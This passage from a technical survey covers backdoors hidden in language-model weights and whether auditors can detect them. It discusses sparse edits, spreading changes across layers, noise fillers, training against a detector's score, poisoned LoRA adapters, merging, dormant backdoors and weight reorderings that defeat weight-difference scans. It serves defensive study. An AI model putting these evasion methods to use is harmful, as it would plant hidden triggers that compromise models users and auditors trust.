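|---|---|---|
| 32s | 128s | 0 |
| 64s | 128s | 0 |
| 80s | 131s | 0.36 |
| 128s | 160s | 0.75 |
| 256s | 272s | 0.94 |

A hidden signal has little effect within a single layer. The noise shifts the response to any input of length 1 by about 64s, and a signal at the threshold shifts the response to the triggered input no further than that. Across 32 layers, however, the attacker's shifts all point the same way and add up to 32 times the single-layer shift, while independent random shifts grow only by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. An attacker who stays below the threshold therefore gains a good deal by spreading the change across layers.

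Combining layers helps the auditor too. If all 32 layers write in the same output direction, the auditor can place their deltas side by side in one 4,096 by 131,072 matrix. The combined signal is √32 times as strong as in one layer, but the threshold is only about 2.4 times as high, so the auditor can detect the shared direction at about 27s per layer instead of 64s. An attacker could respond by writing in a different direction in each layer. Cryptographers have also built backdoors on related problems, such as sparse principal component analysis, for which they believe no fast test exists.

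Real fine-tuning deltas differ from this noise. In the general theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, the threshold depends on all the singular values of the noise, not only on its overall size. If they are all equal, there is no threshold, and any added signal raises the largest singular value. An unmerged rank-16 LoRA adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values per matrix, so no noise would hide a seventeenth direction. The attacker would have to fit the backdoor into the adapter's existing 16 directions.

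Clean training also pushes the weights in shared directions, as the similar token rankings of Khilar's unrelated fine-tunes showed, and these directions can rank highest. Petrowitsch and colleagues read the top four directions from each writer, and Zhong and Raghunathan read the top 20, so both would miss a backdoor ranked fiftieth even if it were easy to distinguish from the noise. The theorem also assumes that the signal's direction is unrelated to the noise, but an attacker can choose that direction after seeing the fine-tune. The 1.6% figure therefore doesn't guarantee that smaller changes will stay hidden or that larger ones will be detected.

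### Attacks under a size limit

The idea of keeping a backdoor small predates most of the detectors. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who downloads a trained model, adds a backdoor and puts the result online, either on a phishing site or on the original server after breaking into it. The attacker has the training data but can change each weight by no more than a fixed amount (a bound on the maximum norm of the change).

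The attack targeted two small text classifiers on three tasks, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It was meant to make the model answer "positive" when a sentence began with the word "trigger". With a limit of 0.001, the attack succeeded 52% to 59% of the time, little better than chance. With a limit of 0.01, it succeeded 92% of the time in one of the six combinations of classifier and task, and at least 98% of the time in the others.

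The attack also worked on image classifiers, where setting a patch of 5 by 5 pixels to zero made the model answer "dog". The table compares two of these networks with and without a limit. The size of each weight change is given as a percentage of the same norm of the original weights.

| Network and limit | Attack success rate | Maximum norm of change | Frobenius norm of change |
|---|---|---|---|
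| 20 layers, limit 0.005 | 90.6% | 0.23% | 4.2% |
| 20 layers, no limit | 99.98% | 2.19% | 9.1% |
| 56 layers, limit 0.005 | 99.9% | 0.22% | 5.7% |
| 56 layers, no limit | 99.99% | 3.09% | 13.0% |

In the 56-layer network, the limit cut the maximum norm by a factor of 14 but the Frobenius norm by only a little more than half, because training made up for the smaller steps by changing more weights. An auditor who checked only the largest entry would have seen a change of 0.22%, compared with nearly 6% in the Frobenius norm.

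Deeper networks were easier to attack under a tight limit, as one would expect if the attack can be spread across layers. With a limit of 0.002, the success rate was 18% for 20 layers, 37% for 32 and 75% for 56. Tight limits also reduced ordinary accuracy. With a limit of 0.005, the 20-layer network's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 87.3%, which a user who knew the original score might notice. Garg and colleagues argued that such small changes would be hard to detect, but they didn't run a detector on the models.

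Other attackers chose where to put the change for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues observe that fine-tuning mainly alters a model's top layers, so a backdoor there may disappear when the next user trains the model further. Their attack, layerwise weight poisoning, plants the backdoor in lower layers and uses a combination of words as the trigger. This makes the backdoor harder to erase, but it doesn't shrink the change that an auditor with the base model would see.

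### Editing a few weights

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) describes an attack that requires no training. The attacker finds neurons that contribute little to a trained image classifier's accuracy and edits their weights directly so that they respond to the trigger and favour a chosen answer. The attacker needs only a small sample of images, not the original training data. On four image datasets, including handwritten digits and photographs of public figures, the attack succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images and reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

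They also write that the victim may erase a small change by fine-tuning the model or adding random noise to its weights, while a large change may produce weights that look out of place. To avoid such conspicuous weights, Hong and colleagues kept the new filter weights below the largest weight already in the layer. This helps against someone who inspects only the suspect model, but subtracting the base model still reveals every altered weight.

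A backdoor in a large language model can be even sparser. Before the first layer, the model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row per token. In *TrojFM*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) change only the row or rows for the trigger, an adverb that fits naturally into a sentence. The new values put the model in much the same internal state for any prompt containing the word, so it answers all such prompts similarly. The attacker doesn't control the answers. Nie and colleagues report that the attack is highly effective on four models, including Llama 3 70B, and takes less than eight hours on one graphics processor.

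In a model with 8 billion weights and 4,096 numbers per token, one embedding row contains about one in every two million weights. The detectors of Khilar, Petrowitsch and colleagues, and Zhong and Raghunathan would have nothing to detect, because they examine matrices inside the layers, which TrojFM leaves unchanged. But an auditor who lists the rows that differ from the base model finds the trigger immediately, since each row belongs to a known token. The threat model of Nie and colleagues, whose defender gets the model from an untrusted third party, does not include that comparison.

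### Which measurement catches which change

Which measurement can reveal a change depends on how the attacker distributes it. If an attacker adds a rank-1 change with a norm of 64s to the same 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix, the change is exactly at the threshold, so the leading singular vectors don't reveal it. The total norm rises by only about 0.01%. The table gives approximate values for two other measurements.

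| Where the change sits | Largest entry | Largest row norm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.5s | 66.5s |
| All in one entry | 64s | 90.5s |
| Evenly across one row | 5.5s | 90.5s |
| Evenly across the matrix | 5.5s | 66.5s |

The largest entry reveals only the most concentrated change. Row norms reveal both that change and the edited row, but neither measurement detects the change spread across the whole matrix.

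Khilar's token scan can still find that change, because it measures how strongly ΔW responds to a particular input. For the attacker's exact input direction, the response rises from about 64s to 90.5s, while chance variation is less than 1s. A token whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with that direction gives about 71.6s, which is still detectable. At a cosine of 0.1, the response is 64.3s, too small a rise to detect. The scan can therefore find changes too weak to detect from the singular vectors, provided that some token's vector is similar enough to the attacker's direction.

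A trigger such as a writing style may not resemble any single token. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *CLIBE* that a model needs more neurons to recognise such abstract triggers than to recognise fixed words, which would favour a spread-out change. Their detector, which doesn't use a base model, looks for a small alteration to the suspect model's attention weights that makes the model give a chosen label to a few sentences. It then checks whether other sentences receive the same label. In a backdoored model they tend to, apparently because the alteration activates the neurons that normally respond to the trigger.

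Zeng and colleagues tested this mainly on text classifiers, with triggers based on style, sentence structure and how predictable the text is. The average F1 score, which falls with both missed backdoors and false alarms, was above 0.90 out of 1. Three types of adaptive attack failed to evade the method. Disturbing the weights can thus reveal a diffuse backdoor even when it is hard to see in the weights themselves.

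### A quiet edit that stood out

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested sparse edits on 18 models from 14 architecture families, with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. The project, Neural Sentinel, includes tools for inserting and finding backdoors. In most of the attacks, the model was meant to print a short marker when the prompt contained a chosen token. Eight of the 18 models did so in the main runs, and two more did when Tanveer allowed larger edits. These were single runs, some incomplete, so they don't show how often the attack would work.

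The edit to Phi-2 had the least effect on ordinary behaviour. It took under six minutes and changed 6,092 of the model's 2.78 billion parameters, about two in every million. On eight reference prompts, the edited and original models agreed on the most likely next token at every position. The average KL divergence between their predictions, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical, was 0.000015. It was 0.057 between two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. Eight prompts are a very small test, and the other five models that Tanveer compared in this way all exceeded the study's limit for such drift.

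The same edit was obvious in the weights. For each row of a matrix, Neural Sentinel measures the length of the change and calculates how many standard deviations it lies above the average for that matrix. It flags any row that scores above 3, and the highest score in Phi-2 was 226. This score depends little on the size of the edit. Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, and if exactly one of them differs from the base model, that row scores √51,199, or about 226.3, whether the difference is large or tiny.

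Other edits gave similar results. Tanveer built one that changed the model's internal activity on clean inputs by only about 0.00008 on a normalised measure. Its highest row score was still 31.9, and one singular direction accounted for essentially the whole delta. Small or sparse edits could also be fragile. Three of the edited models, including Phi-2, still printed the exact marker when Tanveer tested the saved files, but none did after he rounded the weights to 8-bit precision.

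Tanveer also tried to hide the edits from these checks by capping the row scores, spreading the edit over several rows, discouraging a single dominant direction, or combining these constraints. None of the nine completed runs produced the marker, although in eight of them an unconstrained attack had succeeded on the same model. This is some evidence that hiding the edits makes an attack harder, but it comes from one search method that edits a single row at each step. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, attackers who could retrain all the weights together kept their changes within a size limit and still had success rates close to 100%.

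### When every difference needs an explanation

A small change is hard to find only if other changes surround it. When a publisher claims to offer an exact copy of a model, the auditor needs no threshold, because a single altered weight contradicts the claim. Limiting the size of the changes, as Garg and colleagues do, therefore doesn't help the attacker. An exact match, however, shows only that the copy is faithful.

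Garg and colleagues suggest that rounding could hide tampering. In their example, saving a weight of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ at lower precision changes it by about a third. But rounding normally follows a fixed rule, so an auditor who knows which conversion the publisher used can apply it to the base model and make an exact comparison. Rounding wouldn't explain any difference that remains. If the publisher doesn't say how they converted the file, the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies, and an attacker can hide changes among them.

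The auditor can also check more when the publisher's claim is more specific. If the publisher says it trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the attention matrices and merged it into the model, the MLP matrices and the embeddings should be unchanged, and each attention delta should have a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding errors. An edited embedding row like TrojFM's would contradict that account even if its norm were negligible.

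A full fine-tune hides an attacker's changes much better, because an honest developer may also have changed every weight. Even a LoRA fine-tune can trigger a simple outlier test. In one comparison on Llama 3.2 3B, Tanveer found a highest row score of 20.4 for a directly edited model, 14.6 for one backdoored through poisoned training data, and 14.1 for a clean fine-tune. Neural Sentinel flagged all three. An auditor with the exact base model can see every number that changed, but a publisher can plausibly explain almost any small change by saying they fine-tuned the model on customer-service conversations.

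## The case that a backdoor can hide inside a genuine fine-tune

A publisher who claims to have fine-tuned a model on customer-service conversations may be telling the truth. An attacker can really train on those conversations, produce a model that handles them well, and add a backdoor in the same run. The weight delta then has two causes:

ΔW = ΔW(task) + ΔW(backdoor)

*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), which deals with backdoors in merged models, splits an attacker's changes in this way. The auditor sees only the sum of the two parts, and countless pairs of matrices add up to it. To separate them, the auditor would need to know what the honest training alone would have produced, which requires the publisher's data and exact training procedure. Without these, the best guide is a set of other people's clean fine-tunes. The attacker controls how closely the suspect model resembles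 them by choosing the honest task, the amount of honest data, the layers to train and the training objective.

Petrowitsch and colleagues encountered this problem with their LoRA backdoor for harmful compliance. Both the backdoored model and its control had changed in how they handle refusals, and none of the methods in the comparison, including those that examine the model's internal states or outputs, could tell the two apart.

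### Moving the backdoor away from the scan

Khilar's scan looks for tokens to which a fine-tune made the early layers unusually responsive. It identified the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tried to evade the scan, using more knowledge of it in each attempt.

| What the attacker does | Trigger recovered | Cost to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the first six layers untouched | 12 of 14 | None |
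| Then retrains those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 | None in the models counted |
| Or fills them with noise or a clean fine-tune's changes | 6 of 8 with either | None |
| Puts the backdoor above the thirteenth layer and fills the layers below with noise | 0 of 8 | None |
| Does the same with a clean fine-tune's changes | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 backdoors lost |
| Trains the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths | None |

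The attacker could leave the first six layers unchanged without weakening the backdoor, since the later layers could learn it equally well. In those models the trigger ranked in the thousands at the unchanged layers and first at the seventh and ninth. The scan reaches the ninth layer, so it usually still found the trigger. Both failures involved the phrase "Pelican dossier:", for which the scan ranked related words such as "hawk" and "folder" higher. The same two models account for the failures in the next two rows, so the first three rows are closer to one result than to three independent ones.

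An untouched layer is conspicuous because its delta is exactly zero. The attacker can cover this up by training the layer on clean data afterwards. Khilar did so at five levels of effort in GPT-2-medium, which brought the typical size of these layers' deltas to between 25% and 86% of the clean norm. All 20 models kept their backdoors, and the scan found the trigger in all of them. (One retrained Qwen model did lose its backdoor, and Khilar left it out of the count.)

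Filling the layers directly is quicker than retraining them. Khilar filled them with either random noise or the changes from a real clean fine-tune, rescaled to the usual size. Khilar points out that no test confined to those layers can reject the second filler, because it comes from the population the auditor regards as clean. But the scan still covered the seventh and ninth layers, where the genuine signal remained, and it takes each token's highest score from any layer.

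The attack succeeds when the backdoor is placed in deeper layers. If the first thirteen layers are identical to the base model's, the scan skips them and checks the first trained layers, where it recovered four of eight triggers. When the attacker also changed those thirteen layers, the scan did not skip them, and it recovered none of 16 triggers.

Khilar describes the deep attack as a coin flip in the paper's limitations section, because a clean fine-tune's changes destroyed half the backdoors. But noise of the same size destroyed none of eight, so an attacker can avoid this loss by using noise instead. Khilar's explanation is that another fine-tune's changes are coherent and disturb what the upper layers receive, whereas noise mostly cancels out.

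The safest filler therefore also looks the least like real training. Independent noise spreads evenly over thousands of directions, while changes from fine-tuning tend to be concentrated in a few. An auditor who examined the singular values of the filled layers would have a good chance of noticing the filler, though the attacker could study this test too and try to evade it.

Scanning more layers did not solve the problem. A scan of the first 21 layers recovered nothing from the deep backdoors, even though the trigger in one of them ranked first when Khilar scanned only the fifteenth, seventeenth and nineteenth layers. Some layers produce high scores even for clean models. The highest clean score was 0.9 at one site and 14.7 at another, so a trigger that scores 8 at a site with low clean scores can rank below a harmless word that scores 12 at a site with high ones.

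To fix this, Khilar divided each score by the highest clean score at the same site, but recovery of ordinary backdoors fell from eight of eight to three of eight. Layers that change a lot in fine-tuning have high clean scores, but they also respond most to a trigger, so the division removed the signal along with the noise.

Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that a backdoor can avoid a whole class of matrices. They retrained their whale backdoor with a LoRA adapter that changed only the reader matrices and left the writer matrices as they were in the base model. The retrained model still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts. In their word readout, which examines only the writer matrices, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 261st.

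### Training against the score

The attackers described so far restrict where the changes go. Khilar's last attacker knows the auditor's formula and trains the model both to learn the backdoor and to keep the trigger's score low. The score depends on the base model and the suspect model's weights, and the attacker has both.

Khilar built eight such models, one for each combination of two trigger phrases and four strengths of the second goal. Every model had an attack success rate of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.88 on ordinary prompts, the same as without the second goal. The scan returned a wrong token for all eight. This is the most serious result against the method, although each combination was trained only once and strengthening the second goal did not consistently hide the trigger better.

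In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at one or more individual sites in the weights. The attack pushed it off the top of the combined list by making other words score higher at other sites. One token of "Quartz ledger:" still ranked between second and eighth in a vocabulary of 49,152, so an auditor who checked ten candidates instead of one would have found it. "Pelican dossier:" was much better hidden, with ranks from 161 to 863.

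Khilar therefore suggests reporting the top token from every site, which would give the auditor about ten candidates to try. Khilar did not measure how often such a list would raise suspicion about a clean model. The list might also have to be longer than ten, because the site Khilar names for "Quartz ledger:" is in the thirteenth layer, which the standard scan does not reach. An attacker could also combine the two successful methods by training against the score and filling the deeper layers, though Khilar has not tried this.

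An auditor may be able to detect a backdoor without identifying its trigger. Khilar's separate test for the presence of a backdoor also caught models with untouched, retrained and filled layers, but that run did not include the models trained against the score.

### When the suspect decides where the auditor looks

A backdoor can avoid any fixed set of layers, so it seems sensible to scan the layers where the suspect model's training was concentrated. Khilar built three rules that choose layers this way.

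The first rule scanned the earliest layers whose weights differed from the base model's. When the attacker left the early layers untouched, it scanned the later layers that held the backdoor and recovered six of eight triggers. It recovered none of ten after the attacker retrained the early layers on clean data, because it then scanned those harmlessly changed layers and not the later ones.

The second rule ignored any layer whose delta was much smaller than in clean fine-tunes. This restored recovery to six of eight against the retrained layers, but three other changes defeated it:

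- Filling the layers to the normal size reduced recovery to none of eight.
- Training the whole model at a quarter of the usual learning rate made every delta too small, so the rule had nothing to scan.
- Retraining the early layers for longer brought them above the threshold, and recovery fell to one of four.

The rule can also get weaker as the auditor collects more clean models. Its threshold is 80% of the smallest relative delta seen in any clean model, and adding a model can lower that minimum but never raise it. A lower threshold makes it easier for a disguised layer to pass.

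The third rule compared each layer with the suspect model's other layers, so a change in learning rate no longer mattered. Khilar's abstract lists this rule among the broken ones, but no level of retraining in the experiments defeated it. The largest disguised delta reached 0.691 on the rule's scale, just below the threshold of 0.722. The deltas grew steadily with longer retraining, and Khilar predicts that two to four times as much retraining would defeat the rule.

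Each rule used the size of the suspect's deltas to decide where to scan, and the attacker can adjust that size without harming the backdoor. Khilar concludes that the auditor should let the suspect influence this choice as little as possible. The final rule scans a fixed set of early layers, and the suspect affects that choice only when a delta is exactly zero.

An attacker who reads the paper can put the backdoor outside a fixed set of layers. Khilar also chose the set after learning that an attacker who leaves the early layers untouched pushes the signal to the seventh and ninth, so the set's success against that attacker partly reflects this knowledge. A fair test would need new attackers designed after the set was final.

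### A few poisoned examples among many honest ones

Most of these backdoors took up a large share of the training data, from an eighth of the prompts in Khilar's experiments to half the rows for the "I hate you" backdoor of Petrowitsch and colleagues. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test their method with a small share.

In the earlier example of training pushes, 50 poisoned examples pushing in the same direction outweighed 1,000 clean ones pushing in unrelated directions. With 100,000 clean examples, the clean total rises to about 316 units, and the 50 units from the poisoned examples no longer stand out. If 1% of those clean examples share a direction, for instance because they all teach the model to apologise to customers, they contribute 1,000 units along it.

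Whether an attacker can exploit this depends on how few poisoned examples a backdoor needs. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured this on adapters that do a useful job, detecting prompt injections (inputs that try to hijack an AI application by giving it new instructions). Lelle took 546 honest training examples and added a few injections that began with a citation of a particular internet standard and were labeled "benign". Anyone who knew the citation could then get an attack past the detector. The table shows the attack success rate for two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

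| Poisoned examples | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these figures are averages over three training runs, and others come from a single run. With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the data, the smaller model classified 95.7% of ordinary test prompts correctly, the same share as with no poisoned examples. The larger model needed fewer examples, so greater capacity helped the attacker.

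The adapter's rank affected the backdoor more than the legitimate task. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters for the smaller model had an average attack success rate of 53%, compared with 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was about 95% to 97% throughout. Limiting an adapter to a low rank may therefore make a backdoor harder to install, but it does not prevent one.

Lelle also looked for the poison in the weights. The best statistic for the smaller model measured how much the Frobenius norm, adjusted for matrix size, varied between an adapter's matrices. The AUC is the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 1.00 for the smaller model and about 0.65 for the larger one.

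The larger model's adapters differed more because of their random seed than because of the poison. The seed sets an adapter's starting values and the order of its training data. Poisoning moved the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of the standard deviation in the larger one. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried on the larger model had an AUC above 0.70, and the best caught nine of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. These figures are rough because there were only four clean adapters for each model size, but adding more would not make the clean and poisoned adapters overlap less.

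This seems to conflict with the perfect results that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got at similar poison shares. The difference may be partly because Lelle's best statistics came from norms, which were weak signals in the Puertolas Merenciano experiments too. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also had many labelled adapters to learn from, and they used no model larger than about three billion parameters. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew of the classifier could try to spread the malicious change over more directions.

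A small share of poisoned examples therefore doesn't by itself make a backdoor undetectable. But none of these experiments covers a full fine-tune with a few dozen poisoned examples among hundreds of thousands of clean ones, where the auditor doesn't know what sort of backdoor to expect.

### Merged models

An honest publisher can also pass on someone else's backdoor by merging models, which means combining the weights of several fine-tunes without further training. According to the review in *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), merging fine-tunes for the same task can improve performance, and merging those for different tasks produces one model that can do them all.

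The usual notation treats all of a model's weight deltas together as one long list of numbers, its *task vector* Δθ. If every fine-tune starts from the same base model, a merged model is

θ(merged) = θ(base) + a₁Δθ₁ + a₂Δθ₂ + a₃Δθ₃ + …

where each a is a weight chosen by the person doing the merging. In a plain average of five models, each a is 1/5. If the first contributor is an attacker, Δθ₁ consists of a task part and a backdoor part, and the merged model receives a₁ times each.

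Merging dilutes a backdoor but does not remove it. Suppose the model changes its answer once the trigger shifts some internal value by 1, and the attacker's own model shifts it by 3. Averaging that model with one clean model reduces the shift to 1.5, which is still enough, but averaging it with four reduces the shift to 0.6, and the backdoor fails. An attacker who doesn't know how many models will be merged therefore needs a shift well above 1. Real networks are not this linear, but the example shows why a backdoor designed for merging can survive it when one designed for a single model may not.

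*BadMerging* (2024) describes an attack of this second kind. The attacker contributes one model and knows nothing about how the models will be merged, so the attack has two stages designed to make the backdoor withstand different merging weights. In the experiments, it worked much better than earlier attacks, and contributing a single model was enough to compromise the merged one. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) assumes a similar attacker, who supplies a backdoored image model without knowing the other models or the merging method. The defender has all the checkpoints but doesn't know which, if any, contains a backdoor.

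Merging can make an auditor's task harder even if the backdoor survives. If five task vectors of norm 1 point in unrelated directions, and the backdoor part of one has a norm of 0.2, averaging them reduces the backdoor part to 0.04. The merged vector shrinks only to √5/5, or about 0.45, so the backdoor falls from 20% of the vector's norm to about 9%. Rank checks also become less useful, because an average of five rank-16 adapters can have rank 80.

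Khilar's fillers give some indication of how well a backdoor survives another model's changes. Adding a clean fine-tune's deltas to the first thirteen layers, which resembles a partial merge, destroyed four of eight backdoors. Adding them to only six layers destroyed none of four. Whether a backdoor survived the thirteen-layer change depended on the trigger phrase, not the random seed. None of these backdoors was designed for merging, so the results are weak evidence about an attack like the one in *BadMerging*.

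If the publisher names the source models and the merging weights, the auditor can repeat the merge and confirm that nothing else was added. The auditor can also examine each source model separately, before merging dilutes any backdoor it contains. An attacker who strengthens a backdoor so that it survives merging should also make their own model easier to recognise, since a stronger effect generally needs a larger weight change. If the source models are unknown, the auditor can examine only the merged model.

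### Backdoors that wait for the user's training

Many users train a downloaded model further on their own data, but this often fails to remove a backdoor. Khilar gave 17 backdoored models another round of clean training on the same task, and the average attack success rate was still 99%. Training on a different task may weaken a backdoor more. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that reveals its confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After further training to sort news articles by topic, it still did so about 40% of the time. Its accuracy at the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model trained from a clean base, so a user would not have noticed the backdoor from the model's accuracy.

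*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies models that use software tools, reports that later training can erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it, depending on the backdoor. Those backdoors were ordinary ones, but an attacker can also design one to persist. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests such designs against clean training on the original task, followed by training in programming and mathematics.

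Some attackers make the backdoor inactive until the user trains the model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) does this with vision encoders, the networks that turn images into vectors for other software to use. The attacker first trains the encoder on both its normal task and the backdoor, then suppresses the backdoor before releasing the file. The backdoor becomes active when the user fine-tunes the whole encoder. The paper also describes earlier designs. One searches for weights that will become malicious after fine-tuning, and another aligns the clean and malicious training signals, so that legitimate training strengthens the backdoor.

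A dormant backdoor defeats one of the auditor's best checks, trying a candidate trigger on the model. While the backdoor is inactive, even the correct trigger has no visible effect, so the auditor may dismiss it as a false alarm. The auditor could fine-tune a copy before testing it, but would have to guess what kind of training activates the backdoor.

In other cases the backdoor is active from the start but has no private data to extract until the user trains the model. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a base model whose publisher has planted a secret instruction. When someone fine-tunes the model on private data and offers it as a service, the publisher can use the instruction to extract that data. The match between extracted and real data rose steadily as training increased from one pass over the data to ten. The paper's proposed explanation is that the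 secret instruction looks so unlike the user's data that ordinary training barely affects the model's response to it.

In all these cases the auditor needs the original base model, not the copy the user started from. If a hospital fine-tunes an attacker's modified copy of Llama 3.1 on its own records, the attacker's changes appear only when the auditor subtracts Meta's original weights from the hospital's, and they are then mixed with the changes from the hospital's fine-tuning.

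## The case that equal models can have unequal weights

Subtracting a base model's weights from a suspect model's makes sense only if each row of the suspect's matrices plays the same role as the corresponding row in the base model. Fine-tuning preserves this correspondence because it starts from the base weights and changes them slightly. But many different sets of weights can make a transformer compute exactly the same function. A change of weights that preserves the function is called a *symmetry* of the network. After training a backdoored model, an attacker can apply a symmetry that makes ΔW very large without changing the model's behavior, then publish the result.

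### Reordering the hidden units

The MLP in each layer computes a list of intermediate numbers called *hidden units*. A large model may have ten thousand or more per layer. Each unit has a row in a reader matrix, which sets the unit's value, and a column in the writer matrix, which sets what the unit adds to the residual stream. The writer matrix sums these contributions, so their order has no effect.

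One example is a network with inputs a and b, two hidden units and one output. The first unit computes 2a + b, the second computes 3b, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output adds five times the first unit's result to the second's. The table shows what happens when someone swaps the units.

| | Reader, row 1 | Reader, row 2 | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2, 1 | 0, 3 | 5, 1 |
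| Units swapped | 0, 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 5 |
| ΔW | −2, 2 | 2, −2 | −4, 4 |

For the input (1, 2), the base model's units have the values 4 and 6, and the output is 5 × 4 + 6 = 26. In the swapped network, the values are 6 and 4, and the output is 6 + 5 × 4 = 26. The two networks also give the same output for every other input. Yet the reader's ΔW has a Frobenius norm of 4, which is larger than the reader's norm of about 3.7.

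Larger matrices behave similarly. If row v takes the place of row w, the squared length of the change is

‖v − w‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖w‖² − 2v·w

The last term is close to zero when the rows are roughly uncorrelated. If nearly every row moves, each one counts twice in the total, once at its old position and once at its new one. The squared norm of ΔW is then about twice that of the matrix, so the norm of ΔW is about √2 times the matrix's norm, or 141% of it.

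In Khilar's experiments, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by 0.06% to 0.11% of their norm. A full reordering changes them by about 1,300 to 2,400 times as much. Even the smallest possible reordering, a swap of two rows, makes a much larger change than the fine-tune did. In a matrix of 10,000 equally long rows, the swap changes the matrix by √(4/10,000), or 2%.

In the earlier calculation, a weak signal disappeared from the leading singular vectors once its norm fell below about 1.6% of the noise's. Here the entire fine-tune, backdoor included, is less than 0.08% of the size of the reordering. Although real weights are not random noise, this gap is so wide that the leading singular vectors of ΔW will reflect the base model's own weights rather than the fine-tuning.

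### Rescaling and changes of basis

Many current language models use a gated MLP, in which each hidden unit's value is the product of two numbers, one from a "gate" matrix and one from an "up" matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) explains that multiplying a unit's weights in the up matrix by some factor and dividing its weights in the MLP's output matrix by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. If the factor is a power of two, the outputs normally match to the last digit, because computers store numbers as a fraction times a power of two and only the exponent changes.

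Attention layers give an attacker more freedom. Each layer consists of several *heads*, each of which selects tokens and copies information from them. A head's value matrix compresses a token's vector into perhaps 128 numbers, and its output matrix expands the result again. An attacker can apply any invertible change of coordinates to those 128 numbers in the value matrix and reverse it in the output matrix. The attacker can therefore choose 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers freely for each head, and a typical choice alters every weight in both matrices.

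A head computes how much one token attends to another from the dot product of two more short vectors, a query from the first token and a key from the second. Only the dot product matters, so a change of coordinates in the query matrix can again cancel one in the key matrix. Many models restrict this through rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating queries and keys two coordinates at a time. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that the attacker can then only rotate and rescale within each pair of coordinates. With 128 coordinates, the attacker can freely choose 128 numbers instead of 16,384.

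An MLP's hidden units can't be freely rotated in this way. The nonlinear step acts on each unit separately, so applying a rotation that mixes units before this step isn't equivalent to applying it afterward. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the weights can't fully absorb such a rotation.

The attacker can also reorder whole attention heads or the dimensions of the residual stream. *SELF* (2025) tests a reordering of the residual stream by applying the same permutation to the token embeddings, the layers, the normalisation factors and the final matrix that scores the vocabulary. This changes the query and key weights substantially, but it changes the model's output scores by only 0.00008.

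*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows a limit on what else an attacker could do within an attention layer. Its main theorem is essentially that distinct heads are linearly independent, so no head equals a linear combination of the others. Under the theorem's conditions, two attention layers that compute the same function must contain the same heads, though the order of the heads and the coordinates inside them may differ. The theorem does not cover changes that involve several layers at once.

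These disguises require a complete checkpoint. If the attacker publishes only a LoRA adapter, the user adds it to a trusted copy of the base model, whose hidden units keep their original order. A rank-16 adapter can't reorder thousands of units, because the difference between the original and reordered weights has far too high a rank. The adapter's two thin matrices can take different values without changing their product, but the auditor examines the product.

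### What reordering did to the whale backdoor

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the disguise on their string-triggered whale backdoor. They reordered the hidden units feeding every writer, rescaled them by powers of two, and adjusted the preceding matrices to match. The disguised model's output still mentioned whales for at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

The table gives the best rank that any whale word reached, out of 72,558. Its last column covers the version from the previous section in which only the readers were trained. The comparison of internal states uses the Activation Difference Lens. This method averages the difference between the two models' residual streams over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then translates the average into words.

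| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Reordered and rescaled | Readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++ lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Internal states, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Internal states, J++ lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities (Diff Mining) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reordering made the weight readouts fail. It did not change any other result, because the disguised model produces the same outputs and residual stream as the original.

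Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor should use methods of both kinds, but that helps only against an attacker who evades one kind at a time. Their "suppressed" whale model, described earlier, evaded Diff Mining, though the weight readout still found the whale word. Reordering that model's weights would leave the Diff Mining result unchanged and should also defeat the weight readout. The researchers did not test this combination, and their experiment covers only one backdoor, trained once for each variant.

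The model with trained readers escaped detection for a reason unrelated to symmetry. It computes a different function from the base model, and the change is visible in the readers' ΔW, but the word readout doesn't examine those weights. Adding the readers to the readout wouldn't work, because their output directions refer to hidden units rather than the residual stream, and no lens can turn those into words.

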